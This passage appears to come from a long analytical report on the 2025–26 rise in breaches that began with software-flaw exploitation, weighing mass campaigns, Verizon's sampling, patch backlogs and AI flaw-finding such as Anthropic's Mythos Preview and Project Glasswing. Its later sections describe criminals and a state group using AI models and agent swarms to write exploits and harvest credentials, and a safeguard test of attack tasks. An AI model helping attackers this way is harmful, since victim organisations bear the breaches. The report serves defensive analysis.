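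The Oracle campaign shows how a single flaw can change the statistics. Mandiant found attempts to exploit Oracle's E-Business Suite from July 2025 and successful break-ins from August. In September, companies began to receive emails from people who said they belonged to Clop, the extortion brand behind the 2023 MOVEit thefts, and had stolen the companies' documents. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), the malware that the attackers left on the Oracle servers was the malware its investigators saw most often in 2025. It displaced Cobalt Strike Beacon, a general-purpose tool used by many gangs, which had ranked first for the previous five years.

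A gang with a working exploit for a popular product can use it against every organisation that runs the product. Stolen passwords usually have to be tried company by company, and many will have expired or will need a second proof of identity. Some large campaigns use stolen credentials, though. In 2024 criminals used stolen logins to take data from many customers of Snowflake, a cloud data service, and in August 2025 others used login tokens stolen from Salesloft Drift, a sales tool, to reach many companies' Salesforce accounts. Both campaigns will have added to the figures for credential abuse in their years. But Verizon's month-by-month review of the year to October 2025 includes major waves of exploitation against products from Ivanti, SAP, Microsoft, Citrix and Cisco.

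Criminals, more than spies, seem to have driven the latest rise. In the 2025 edition, 20% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, and spies may have accounted for about 12 of those 20 points, leaving 8 for everyone else. In the 2026 edition, that share rose to 31%, but espionage made up only 13% of all breaches. Even if every espionage breach began with a flaw, attackers with other motives, mostly money, would account for the remaining 18 points. On these rough figures, their share at least doubled, which fits a year of mass extortion.

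The rise in supplier involvement in breaches, from 30% to 48%, largely overlaps with the rise in exploitation, though some accounts list it as a further cause. Verizon counts a breach as involving a third party when the attacker got in through a flaw in a vendor's product, and says that this covers most of its exploitation cases.

### The breaches Verizon added

The 2025 edition of Verizon's breach report covered 12,195 breaches and the 2026 edition more than 22,000, partly because Verizon collected more cases in bulk from public campaigns. These additions could have raised exploitation's share even if attackers had not changed their methods.

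Suppose, in round numbers, that 12,000 breaches in the new edition are just like those of the year before, with exploitation accounting for 20%, and that Verizon then added 10,000 more.

| Hypothetical | Breaches | Began with exploitation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kinds of case as before | 12,000 | 2,400 | 20% |
| Added cases | 10,000 | 4,400 | 44% |
| Total | 22,000 | 6,800 | 31% |

If 44% of the added cases involved exploitation, that would account for the whole rise. The same calculation using the smaller totals behind Verizon's two charts of how attackers first got in gives about 42%.

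A 44% share would require about 3,000 victims of single-flaw campaigns, all reached by exploitation, together with 7,000 ordinary breaches at the old rate of 20%. The figure of 3,000 is not far-fetched for a year that included the Oracle, SAP and SharePoint campaigns. In Verizon's own data, exploitation was the way in for 42% of breaches in the Asia-Pacific region, 44% in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 47% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but only 30% in North America. The overall share therefore depends on which regions and contributors supply the cases. Verizon attributes part of Asia-Pacific's unusual profile to who sends it data from there.

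Verizon doesn't claim that its sample represents all breaches, and it acknowledges that publicly disclosed breaches are more likely to enter its data than secret ones. The year before, according to CPO Magazine's *2025 Verizon DBIR* (2025), Verizon's researchers thought that a general increase in incident reporting might have contributed to the earlier rise.

However, there are two reasons not to attribute the whole change to sampling. One is that, according to Verizon, the share of breaches in which attackers used stolen passwords at any stage, including after the initial break-in, held steady at 36%. If 3,000 of the added cases had involved a software flaw and no stolen password, that share should have fallen to about 31%. Many intruders in the campaigns may have gone on to use passwords, or the added cases may have been less weighted toward software flaws than the hypothetical assumes.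 Either way, the simplest version of the sampling argument doesn't quite fit the data.

The added breaches also really happened. If similar campaigns took place in 2024 and Verizon missed their victims, then the 20% was too low and the true rise was smaller than eleven points. If they were new in 2025, the rise was real. The published figures would be the same either way. Bulk collection of ransomware cases might have pulled exploitation's share down, since gangs that publish lists of their victims seldom explain how they got into each one.

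### Weighing the four

Campaigns against single products, combined with Verizon's greater ability to collect data on their victims, probably account for most of the eleven points. This is a judgement, because nobody outside Verizon can break down the total. The two causes also overlap, since bulk collection will catch the sort of campaign that hits hundreds of organisations and makes the news. The repair backlog probably added a few points by leaving more organisations open to attack after fixes came out. AI probably contributed least.

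Verizon could settle much of the sampling question by recalculating both years using only the contributors who supplied data in each, and leaving out the bulk-collected campaigns. Exploitation's reported share rose from about 20% to about 30%, and the less it rose in the recalculation, the more of that increase would be due to changes in data collection. Verizon has done something similar for ransom payments. It added several new sources this year, recalculated the medians for 2023 and 2024, and found that payments were still falling.

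Counting campaigns as well as victims would also help. If exploitation's share of breaches fell to its old level when the Oracle, SAP and SharePoint cases were removed, that would suggest a few bad products caused the rise. A share that stayed high would suggest attackers were having more success with flaws of every kind.

To test whether the repair backlog helps explain the shift, researchers would need to know how long a fix had been available when each breach began, because slow repair can explain only breaches that happened after a fix came out. They could then compare organisations that usually repair KEV flaws within a week with similar ones that take two months, and see which group had more breaches.

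AI is the hardest of the four to test. The most direct test would compare the flaws malicious users asked an AI model about, and when they asked, with the flaws attackers later used in breaches. But the data Anthropic shared classify its users' requests by general technique, and Verizon's breach records are anonymous, so the two can't be matched this way.

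## Are attackers using new flaws or old ones?

The age of the flaws attackers use is a more direct test of AI's effect than the share of breaches that involve exploitation. If attackers had become better at finding flaws, they would use more of them before a fix exists, and if they could write exploits faster, they would use known flaws sooner after a fix is released. Otherwise, they would mostly keep using flaws that have worked for years.

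### The life of a flaw

A flaw becomes a security problem when someone finds it. A researcher who finds one usually tells the software's maker privately, so that the maker can write a fix before the public announcement, called disclosure. The flaw gets a CVE number, an identifier in the public register that includes a year, and the fix normally comes out at about the same time as disclosure. Later, someone may publish exploit code, or enough detail for others to write it. Criminals then add the code to programs that scan the whole internet for machines without the fix, and use the flaw in mass attacks.

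Attackers exploit only a small share of published flaws. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks exploits, counted more than 48,000 flaws published in 2025. By the end of the year, 26% of those with a 2025 number had public exploit code or details. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports 1.4 newly exploited flaws for every 100 newly published ones in the first half of 2026.

The same flaw can be a zero-day for one victim and a known flaw for another, depending on whether the attack came before or after the fix. Mandiant tracked at least two groups that used the SharePoint flaw before Microsoft's fixes of 20 and 21 July 2025, and three more that used it afterwards. Calling the flaw a zero-day doesn't show whether a particular victim could have installed a fix, since a victim attacked on 15 July could not have, while one attacked on 15 August had had more than three weeks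 to do so.

### Most attack traffic targets old flaws

Verizon's analysts checked how often attackers still try the flaws on CISA's KEV list. The list held 1,526 flaws in February 2026, and the analysts found activity against 991 of them in the previous twelve months. An algorithm grouped the 991 by how often activity appeared, and nearly half fell into a group Verizon calls "Persistent", with activity on 96% of days on average. Only 20% of the flaws in that group entered the public register in 2024 or 2025. Organisations had had about two years or more to install fixes for the rest.

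Most flaws on the KEV list are old, so this doesn't mean that attackers prefer old flaws. CISA added 431 flaws to the list in 2024 and 2025, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV additions by month*. At least 50 of those had CVE numbers from 2023 or earlier, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). Flaws from 2024 and 2025 therefore make up at most about a quarter of the list, not much more than their 20% share of the persistent group. Attackers' scanners seem to work through the whole list fairly evenly.

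Attackers were still trying mostly old flaws after stronger AI models appeared in spring 2026. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation data, charts the flaws that attackers tried against decoy machines between 1 and 7 September 2026. Five of the seven flaws named on the chart date from 2017 to 2023, and the other two from 2025.

Decoys and sensors record attempts, though, whether or not they succeed, and trying an old flaw takes an attacker almost no effort. Most of the machines that once had a flaw from 2017 have since been fixed or scrapped, so nearly all the attempts fail. Sensors also miss careful attackers. A spy who uses a flaw against six chosen ministries never touches a decoy, which may be one reason the data showed no activity against 535 of the listed flaws. Both problems make old flaws look more important than they are in actual breaches.

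#### Quiet flaws tend to stay quiet

GreyNoise, one of Verizon's research partners, reported that attackers can suddenly return to flaws discovered years ago. Verizon's analysts tried to estimate how likely this is, using about 1.4 million observations of roughly 1,000 flaws over six years. For each flaw on each day, they recorded the time since the last known attack and whether another attack followed within 30 days.

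The chance that attackers will use a flaw again in the next month roughly halves after 30 days without an attack. It halves again by 90 days, and again by about nine months. After about a year, they are no more likely to use the flaw than one they have never used.

How recently a flaw was attacked is a better guide to whether it will be attacked next than how old it is. A flaw from 2017 that attackers tried yesterday is more likely to be attacked tomorrow than one from last spring that nobody has tried since the summer. An organisation that can fix only one flaw this week might therefore do better to choose one with recent attacks, even if CISA has not yet listed it, than a listed one that nobody has used for months.

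Verizon's explanation is that attackers have to write exploits and keep their scanning systems running, and can maintain only so many at once. Its analysts add that AI tools could change this by automating the work. If so, attackers should start returning more often to flaws that have been quiet for a year. The six years of data end too early to show whether the 2026 models have had that effect.

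### The biggest campaigns of 2025 began with new flaws

By contrast, the flaws Mandiant saw most often in its 2025 cases, in SAP, Oracle and SharePoint software, all began as zero-days. Mandiant writes only that the August break-ins through the Oracle flaw "may constitute" zero-day use, but Charrier and colleagues date the first use to 9 August 2025 at the latest, weeks before Oracle had a fix.

A new flaw can do so much harm because every machine running the product is open to attack on the first day. Suppose a gang tries a zero-day on 1,000 company servers and gets into 900 of them. To get into 900 servers through a 2018 flaw that remains on one server in 500, the gang would have to try 450,000.

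Even so, most of the groups that Mandiant saw using the SAP and SharePoint flaws (nine of at least fifteen) started doing so after the fix was available. The counts don't show how many victims each group had.

Few criminals use zero-days. Charrier and colleagues linked nine of the 90 zero-days they recorded in 2025 to groups that were probably or certainly after money, up from five in 2024 but below the ten in 2023. For the first time in Google's records, commercial surveillance companies, which sell spying tools to customers such as governments, accounted for more zero-days than state espionage groups did. Much of the yearly count therefore has little to do with stealing company data. The group behind the Oracle thefts, or others linked to it, used zero-days in 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025, so the method is older than the AI tools that might now help with it.

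VulnCheck also found many early attacks in its own list of exploited flaws, which is much longer than CISA's. Its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) covers 884 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in 2025. Attackers had used 29% of them on or before the day the CVE number was published, up from 23.6% in 2024. The 29% refers to VulnCheck's list, not CISA's, although it is sometimes quoted as a share of "KEV flaws". It also isn't exactly the share of zero-days, because a maker can release a fix before the CVE number is published.

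### How the average can be negative

Mandiant reports that the mean time to exploit fell to an estimated minus seven days in 2025, meaning that exploitation began, on average, a week before the fix. Nearly all attacks could still use old flaws, so this average doesn't show that fixing known flaws is now pointless. In the invented example below, attackers use twenty flaws in a year, five of them new.

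| Flaw | First known attack | Attempts this year |
|---|---|---|
| New flaw A | 40 days before the fix | 2,000 |
| New flaw B | 20 days before the fix | 2,000 |
| New flaw C | 5 days before the fix | 2,000 |
| New flaw D | 10 days after the fix | 2,000 |
| New flaw E | 20 days after the fix | 2,000 |
| Fifteen older flaws | in earlier years | 90,000 in total |

The mean time to exploit for the five new flaws is minus seven days, meaning attackers first used them an average of seven days before a fix, yet 90% of the attempts used old flaws. The mean counts each new flaw only at its first use, so later attempts don't affect it. It is also sensitive to extreme values. If the attackers who found flaw A had started five days before the fix instead of 40, the mean would be zero.

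The choice of which flaws to count matters even more. Suppose a sixth flaw, published five years ago, had its first known attack this year. Including it would raise the mean from minus seven days to nearly 300. Google's analysts have typically studied flaws disclosed in a given year. Their study of 2023, reported in TechRadar's *Attackers are getting worryingly good at exploiting zero-days, Google Mandiant says*, covered 138 exploited flaws disclosed that year. VulnCheck includes flaws of any age, and its median time from publication to first evidence of exploitation was 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026. Because the two firms count different flaws, their figures can differ by four months and both be correct.

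VulnCheck's breakdown by age helps to explain the drop from 120 days to 80.

| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1 to 2 years after | 92 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
| 2 to 4 years after | 117 (13%) | 37 (7%) |
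| More than 4 years after | 111 (13%) | 55 (11%) |
| All | 884 | 495 |

The share of flaws that attackers used within a month of publication barely changed, from 38% in 2025 to 39% in early 2026, although VulnCheck takes the shorter median as a sign that attackers are moving faster. The median fell largely because fewer flaws more than two years old joined the list, where their share dropped from 26% to 19%.

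The second row does show a change, with attackers starting to use 80 flaws between one and 31 days after publication in all of 2025 and 75 in just six months of 2026. The monthly rate nearly doubled, while the rate of use on or before publication fell slightly. We would expect this if attackers were getting quicker at using known flaws and no better at finding new ones. Six months is a short period, however, and a third of the flaws VulnCheck added during it were in website-building software, mostly WordPress plugins, which rarely give attackers access to company systems such as payroll.

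### The yearly counts

Google counts exploited zero-days each year and revises its figures as more cases come to light. Stone and Sadowski's *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (2024) reported 97 for 2023, over 50% more than in 2022 but fewer than the 106 of 2021. Google's figure for 2023 is now 100. Its count for 2024 was initially 75, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google report finds drop in zero-day exploitation in 2024* (2025), and is now 78. The time-to-exploit figures for 2021 to 2023 come from Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* (2024), and the others come from Mandiant.

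| Year | Zero-days (Google) | Flaws added to CISA's KEV list | Mean time to exploit | Used by publication day (VulnCheck) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | – | – | 63 days | – |
| 2021 | 106 at first count | 311 (November and December) | 32 days, with 2022 | – |
| 2022 | fewer than 65 at first count | 555 | 32 days, with 2021 | – |
| 2023 | 100 | 187 | 5 days | – |
| 2024 | 78 | 186 | −1 day | 24% |
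| 2025 | 90 | 245 | −7 days (estimate) | 29% |
| 2026 | no full count yet | 324 by 27 November | no figure yet | 23% (January to June) |

Zero-days show no clear trend. Charrier and colleagues say the counts are stabilising between 60 and 100 a year and call 2023 the record, so Google must since have lowered its figure for 2021. The increase of twelve in 2025 is weaker evidence of a rise than it looks, because half of it came from mobile phones. The mobile count rose from nine to 15, partly because attackers had to combine three or more flaws to break into one device, and each such attack adds at least three to the total. The counts also include only zero-days that someone detected and disclosed.

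Yearly additions to CISA's list are comparable only from 2023, because CISA launched the list in November 2021 and spent the following months adding flaws that attackers had used in the past, including 226 in March 2022. Additions were about the same in 2023 and 2024, then rose by 32% in 2025.

The mean time to exploit fell by 70 days between 2018 and 2025, but most of the drop came by 2023. It fell 31 days by 2021–22, mostly before generative AI was widely used, and another 27 in 2023, when AI models were far weaker than today's. It fell only 12 more days after that.

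Part of the early fall came from a rise in the share of exploited flaws that were zero-days, from about 60% in Google's earlier studies to 70% in 2023. The share seems to have held since then. Google counted 127 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in 2025, and if its 90 zero-days are among them, they make up 71%. If so, the further drop to minus seven days must have another cause. Attackers may have used known flaws sooner, or kept their zero-days secret for longer. Longer secrecy would lower the average even if attackers were no faster. Many recent targets are network devices that keep poor records, which could make attacks harder to notice.

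### After April 2026

CISA's list now shows a clear break, but it came in August. The table compares KBY Technologies' monthly counts for the two years.

| Flaws added to the KEV list | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 73 | 71 | −3% |
| April to July | 79 | 101 | +28% |
| August to 27 November | 72 | 152 | +111% |
| Total | 224 | 324 | +45% |

Much of the April-to-July rise came from April, when CISA added 31 flaws. SecPod, a security company, notes that they included a substantial set of old Microsoft and Adobe flaws. Without April, the increase is from 64 to 70. CISA added 43 flaws in September, the most in any month since June 2022, when it was still filling the list.

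No single product explains the jump. Cisco's flaws rose from 7 to 22, which accounts for only 15 of the extra 100, and the number of vendors with at least one listed flaw rose from 92 to 123. In the 2025 campaigns, by contrast, attackers reached a great many victims through a few products.

Most of the additions are recent flaws. KBY Technologies found that 231 of the 324 (71%) have 2026 numbers, and that flaws from 2023 or earlier fell from 22% of additions in 2025 to 13% in 2026. To compare flaws of the same age, the 2026 figure should also include those from 2024. That would put it between 13% and 29%, depending on how many of the 51 additions with 2024 or 2025 numbers are from 2024, so the share of older flaws may not have fallen.

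Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also reports a rise. Greig (2026), in *Google*, writes that from January to August 2026 attackers used 141 of the flaws disclosed in that period, compared with 127 for all of 2025. The monthly rate rose by about two-thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6. Google attributes this to attackers quickly using known flaws rather than to "a flood of new zero-days", and suspects that AI tools may be helping them.

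If zero-days had continued at the 2025 rate, there would have been about 60 in those eight months. The other 81 flaws would be known ones, compared with about 25 in a typical eight months of 2025, so attackers would have been taking up newly disclosed flaws at roughly three times the earlier rate. For example, Google saw one group using a February flaw in BeyondTrust's software within four days of disclosure and five more within seven. That was before April, and the reported totals are not split by month, so neither shows whether the pace changed in the spring.

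VulnCheck's list, which runs only to June, gained 495 entries in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months. That implies about 450 new entries in the second half of 2025 and 434 in the first. The number of new entries rose steadily over these 18 months, but only three of those months fall after March 2026.

The lists differ too much in size for any one of them to answer the question. In the first half of 2026, CISA added 146 flaws, while Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counted 239 by the company's own method. Of the 495 flaws VulnCheck counted, it saw attackers use 61 against its own decoy machines, and only 12 of those 61 were on CISA's list. A jump in CISA's figures could therefore come from CISA finding or accepting more evidence. The other lists don't yet extend far enough to check CISA's figures for the autumn.

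The number of flaws available to attackers has also grown. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, more than two and a half times the 2025 average of about 4,000. From August onwards, CISA added flaws to its list at about twice the rate of a year earlier. The disclosure counts come from different sources, but they suggest that attackers are using a similar or slightly smaller fraction of a much larger supply. The list could grow this fast without attackers becoming more skilled, as long as they kept exploiting about the same share of flaws.

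Attackers can use more flaws without causing more breaches. CISA marks flaws it knows ransomware gangs have used, and it has marked 28 of this year's additions, compared with 29 at the same point last year. SecPod cautions that ransomware gangs may also have used unmarked flaws, and CISA may mark some of the autumn's flaws later. In responders' figures for July to September 2026, exploitation accounted for about 30% of cases, much as in 2025. So far, the break after August has appeared in the number of different flaws attackers use, but not in how they get into organisations.

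## Has AI's skill at finding software flaws reached real breaches?

Attackers have used a wider range of software flaws in 2026 than in 2025, and Google suspects that AI is helping them. For a flaw found by AI to cause a breach, someone must turn it into a working exploit. An attacker must then get that exploit or write another, find a victim that has not installed a fix, and use the flaw to reach data. Researchers showed many times in 2026 that AI can find flaws and write working exploits. There is much less evidence for the later steps.

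### What Claude Mythos Preview found

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain widely used software, in a programme called Project Glasswing, rather than releasing it to the public. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation. About 50 organisations had access at first. Anthropic added about 150 more in June, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026).

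Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that after one month the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws (rated high or critical). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with a weaker Claude model. Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for other companies, found 2,000 bugs in its own critical systems and rated 400 of them serious.

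By Anthropic's count, the total has since grown to at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July, The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports. Anthropic expects the true figure to be at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. The public register gained 93,450 flaws from all sources between January and early November, so most of the flaws found through Glasswing almost certainly have no entry there. A company has little reason to register a flaw in a service it runs itself, and outsiders can't check Anthropic's total.

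Anthropic's own scans of open-source software, whose code anyone can read, are easier to track because Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of them. The dashboard showed these figures on 2 November.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| Those firms confirmed it as real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported it to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
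| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers fixed the flaw | 629 |

The outside firms confirmed 94% of what they reviewed, but they had reviewed only a sixth of the possible flaws and gave priority to the serious ones. The unreviewed findings may be less reliable. Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without outside review, up from 1,129 in May. This saves Anthropic time but leaves more checking to the maintainers, some of whom had already asked the company in the spring to slow down. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool built into many other programs, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanning service, rated six as low severity and were still assessing nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*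 (2026).

The news article *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a lower figure of 217 fixes, which VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity took from Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger names a flaw only after its disclosure period ends, while the dashboard counts every fix Anthropic knows of, which probably explains most of the gap. Neither figure covers flaws that Glasswing partners fixed in their own products.

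### Other companies' models

Withholding Mythos Preview protects people only if other models can't do the same work. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026), a well-known security writer, dismissed the idea that the model finds flaws better than its rivals and criticised Anthropic for releasing so little detail. The Firefox comparison suggests that Mythos Preview improved on earlier Claude models, but it doesn't show how Mythos Preview compares with other companies' models.

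Other companies were doing similar work. Google reported in 2024 that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and OpenAI introduced an agent for finding flaws, Aardvark, in October 2025. In May 2026, VulnCheck noted a 563% rise in published flaws in Google's Chrome browser. It suspected that some combination of Mythos and Google's own models had caused the rise, but had no confirmation. Businesses also used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks.

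Anthropic and OpenAI said on 5 December 2026 that unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*). The companies named no algorithms, are withholding their methods and see no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Nobody has reported a breach that used these weaknesses.

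### From a flaw to a usable exploit

Mythos Preview can also write exploits. It built one for wolfSSL, a cryptography library in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker run a convincing fake of a bank's website. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks.

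Criminals without approved access face the safeguards that AI companies put on their models. In October, Anthropic tested its safeguards with 50 attack tasks on Claude Opus 5.5. They blocked every task at the first prompt for an ordinary user. They blocked none for approved security testers, who use the model with fewer restrictions, and the model completed 34. So Anthropic's model has much of the skill an attacker would want, and the safeguards are the main obstacle. Anthropic's safeguards don't stop someone who uses a different company's model.

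Attackers can also benefit from AI's discoveries without using AI. Once a software maker publishes a fix, anyone can study it to learn what the flaw was. Attackers are known to have used two flaws from Anthropic's work, both after the flaws became public.

### Attacks in the real world

The software with the most known victims is Ghost, a program for running blogs and news sites. Anthropic used Claude to find a critical flaw in it, and Ghost's developers released a fix in February 2026, before Project Glasswing began (The Hacker News, 2026). Attackers started exploiting the flaw on 7 May, according to Intertec Systems' *CVE-2026-26980 Ghost Exploited to Hijack 700+ Sites for ClickFix Attacks* (2026). The Chinese security lab QiAnXin XLab identified more than 700 affected sites. TechRadar's *Ghost CMS flaw hijacked to target hundreds of websites with ClickFix attacks* (2026) lists Harvard,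 Oxford and the search engine DuckDuckGo among them, and ThaiCERT's *Critical SQL Injection Vulnerability in Ghost CMS Exploited to Inject Malicious Scripts* (2026) also mentions personal blogs.

The flaw let attackers read a site's database and take its administrator key. They then altered its articles so that visitors saw ClickFix pages, which trick people into running the attackers' commands. AI's only known role was finding the flaw. Site owners had almost three months to install the fix before the attacks, about twice the 43 days that the typical organisation in Verizon's data takes to repair a listed flaw on every machine.

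It is hard to say whether AI made things better or worse for Ghost's users. If Claude had not found the flaw, these attackers might never have learned of it. But another attacker might have found it first and used it before a fix existed, when even the most careful site owner would have been exposed.

The other flaw is in Rejetto HFS, a file-sharing program. The Hacker News' *Attackers Target Rejetto HFS Flaw That Enables Admin Session Forgery and RCE* (2026) reports that attackers tried to use it after someone published demonstration code. Arghire (2026) reported the attacks on 5 October in *Exploitation Hits Rejetto HFS Vulnerability Discovered by AI*. CISA added the flaw to its KEV list eight weeks later, on 30 November, and gave federal agencies until 3 December to fix it (KBY Technologies, *Rejetto HFS CVE-2026-61500 on CISA KEV*, 2026). The entry doesn't establish that anyone lost data,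 because CISA also counts failed attempts.

VulnCheck has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and has seen attackers use only these two. In early 2026, 1.4 flaws were newly exploited for every 100 published. At that rate, attackers would have used about six of the 442. The comparison is rough because the general rate includes old flaws and many of the 442 are recent. Still, the flaws traced to Anthropic don't seem to have been unusually useful to attackers.

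#### Exploits that attackers built with AI

On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. The script bypassed the second login step in a popular open-source, web-based tool for managing computers. Criminals planned to use it in a mass attack, but errors in how they used it probably got in the way, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). Google told the software's maker, which released a fix. Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026) adds that Google caught the group before the mass attack began, and no victims are known.

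Google's analysts were highly confident that AI had helped because the script had the explanatory notes and tidy formatting of a textbook example, along with an invented severity score. But these clues are better evidence that AI wrote the script than that AI found the flaw, because a person could have found the flaw and asked a chatbot for the code.

Google didn't think the criminals had used its own Gemini model, and Hackread's *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Develop a Zero-Day Exploit* reports that Google also thought they were unlikely to have used Claude Mythos. If Google is right, they developed the exploit with a less restricted model, and limiting access to Mythos would not have prevented the attempt.

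Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had directed Claude against about 30 organisations, with Claude writing some of the exploit code, and had broken into only a few. Anthropic could see the group's activity on its own service, which is much stronger evidence of AI use than the style of a script. The group also relied on ordinary hacking tools, though.

By autumn 2026, AI agents were doing more of the work in attacks. In a case that Google described in September, a criminal broke into one organisation's cloud systems and set up a group of AI agents there. In under six hours, the agents scanned for and collected thousands of passwords and keys belonging to other organisations, fixing their own technical problems as they went, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). Mandiant's investigators identified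 the AI coding chatbot, the prompt and the written playbooks used to run the operation, so there is little doubt about AI's role. But the number of organisations breached with the stolen credentials could be far smaller than the number of credentials.

The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes more attackers moving from simple prompts to groups of AI agents. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that one such system exploited flaws that already had fixes, without any human input. Of Google's published cases, this comes closest to showing AI's skill at finding flaws leading all the way to an attack. It also fits the rise in attackers' use of known flaws that Google reported for the first eight months of 2026.

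### Each fix helps attackers as well

AI lets software makers remove flaws that attackers might otherwise have found. Once Mozilla removes a flaw from Firefox, for example, it is gone from every later version. But until users install the new version, attackers can study the fix to learn where the old one is weak.

Researchers usually wait 90 days before describing a flaw, or about 45 days after a fix comes out, so that people have time to update. The delay helps less with open-source software, because the corrected code is public. An attacker can compare it with the old code at once, and AI makes the comparison quicker. Suppose an organisation installs a fix two weeks after its release. It is safe if a skilled person needs three weeks from the release to write an exploit, but it is exposed for twelve days if an AI model writes one in two days.

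More fixes also mean more work. Palo Alto Networks, which makes firewalls, included over five times as many fixes as usual in one release, and Microsoft expects its own releases to keep growing. The number of flaws can overstate the extra work. Firefox's 271 fixes reached most users as one automatic update, but updating is much harder for a company that has to test its accounting server and take it offline each time.

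AI can also write fixes, and many Glasswing partners use Mythos for this. People still need to review the fixes because they can introduce new flaws, according to The Hacker News, which cites research by the security companies 1Password and Veracode.

### Discovery or repair?

One reason to expect a large change soon is that no company keeps a lead in AI for long. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027), and that some might release them without safeguards. Attackers could then use those models to find flaws that maintainers have not yet fixed. Anthropic alone has recorded thousands of these flaws, and Garrity's count of duplicates suggests that others can find them. Anthropic's ledger marked two findings as duplicates in early September and 1,670 in early November. The jump probably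 includes older cases, because Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, but it still means that more than one finder knew about many of the flaws.

The Ghost attackers had to wait for someone else to publish a flaw, but with a strong AI model they could look for one themselves in whatever software their chosen victims run. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded in a September study that AI is already "measurably changing" the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Google's chief analyst, quoted by ITPro, expects criminals to favour attacks that are "faster than we can respond to". Breach reports for 2025 came too early to be evidence against these claims.

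One argument that repair is the limit is that attackers already have far more flaws than they use. Intruders still get into organisations through flaws that have had fixes for months. Another 100,000 flaws would add little for a criminal who can already break in with last year's. On the defenders' side, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings to its ledger between early September and early November, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15. Anthropic says checking and fixing flaws, rather than finding them, now holds back security.

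However, the Glasswing figures cover only whether maintainers have written fixes, not whether organisations have installed them. An unfixed flaw that only Anthropic and the maintainer know about harms nobody. Ghost's maker had released its fix in February, and the damage came from sites that hadn't installed it. So we can infer little about the current rate of breaches from the low number of open-source fixes, although that number would matter a great deal if attackers gained equally good models.

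The two arguments are also compatible. If organisations are slow to install fixes, faster exploit-writing gives attackers longer to break into unpatched machines. The disagreement is about what currently limits the number of breaches. If the limit is the effort of writing and maintaining exploits, as Verizon's analysts suspect, AI should cause many more breaches by making exploits easier to produce. If attackers are instead short of time to work through stolen data, negotiate ransoms and launder the money, extra exploits will add far fewer.

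The evidence up to autumn 2026 weakly favours the second view. Exploitation of software flaws made up a steady share of incident responders' cases even as attackers used many more flaws. But other kinds of attack may have grown just as fast, which would hide a rise in exploitation, and few criminals have yet had a model as capable as Mythos without safeguards.

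## What have attackers been caught doing with AI?

AI companies can see what their customers ask for, so their records of banned accounts show how criminals use the models they already have. The fullest published record comes from Anthropic, and two studies draw on it. Verizon's 2026 breach report used eleven months of data on 793 people or groups. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) added a twelfth month, for a total of 832 accounts. Nearly all the accounts appear in both studies, so agreement between them isn't independent confirmation.

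Both studies use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods kept by the American non-profit MITRE, to classify what people did with Claude. The catalogue numbers each method, or technique, and groups techniques under 14 broad aims, such as getting in, avoiding detection and moving from one machine to another. The researchers recorded a technique whether the user asked Claude to write code for it or had Claude carry it out.

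### What the account holders wanted

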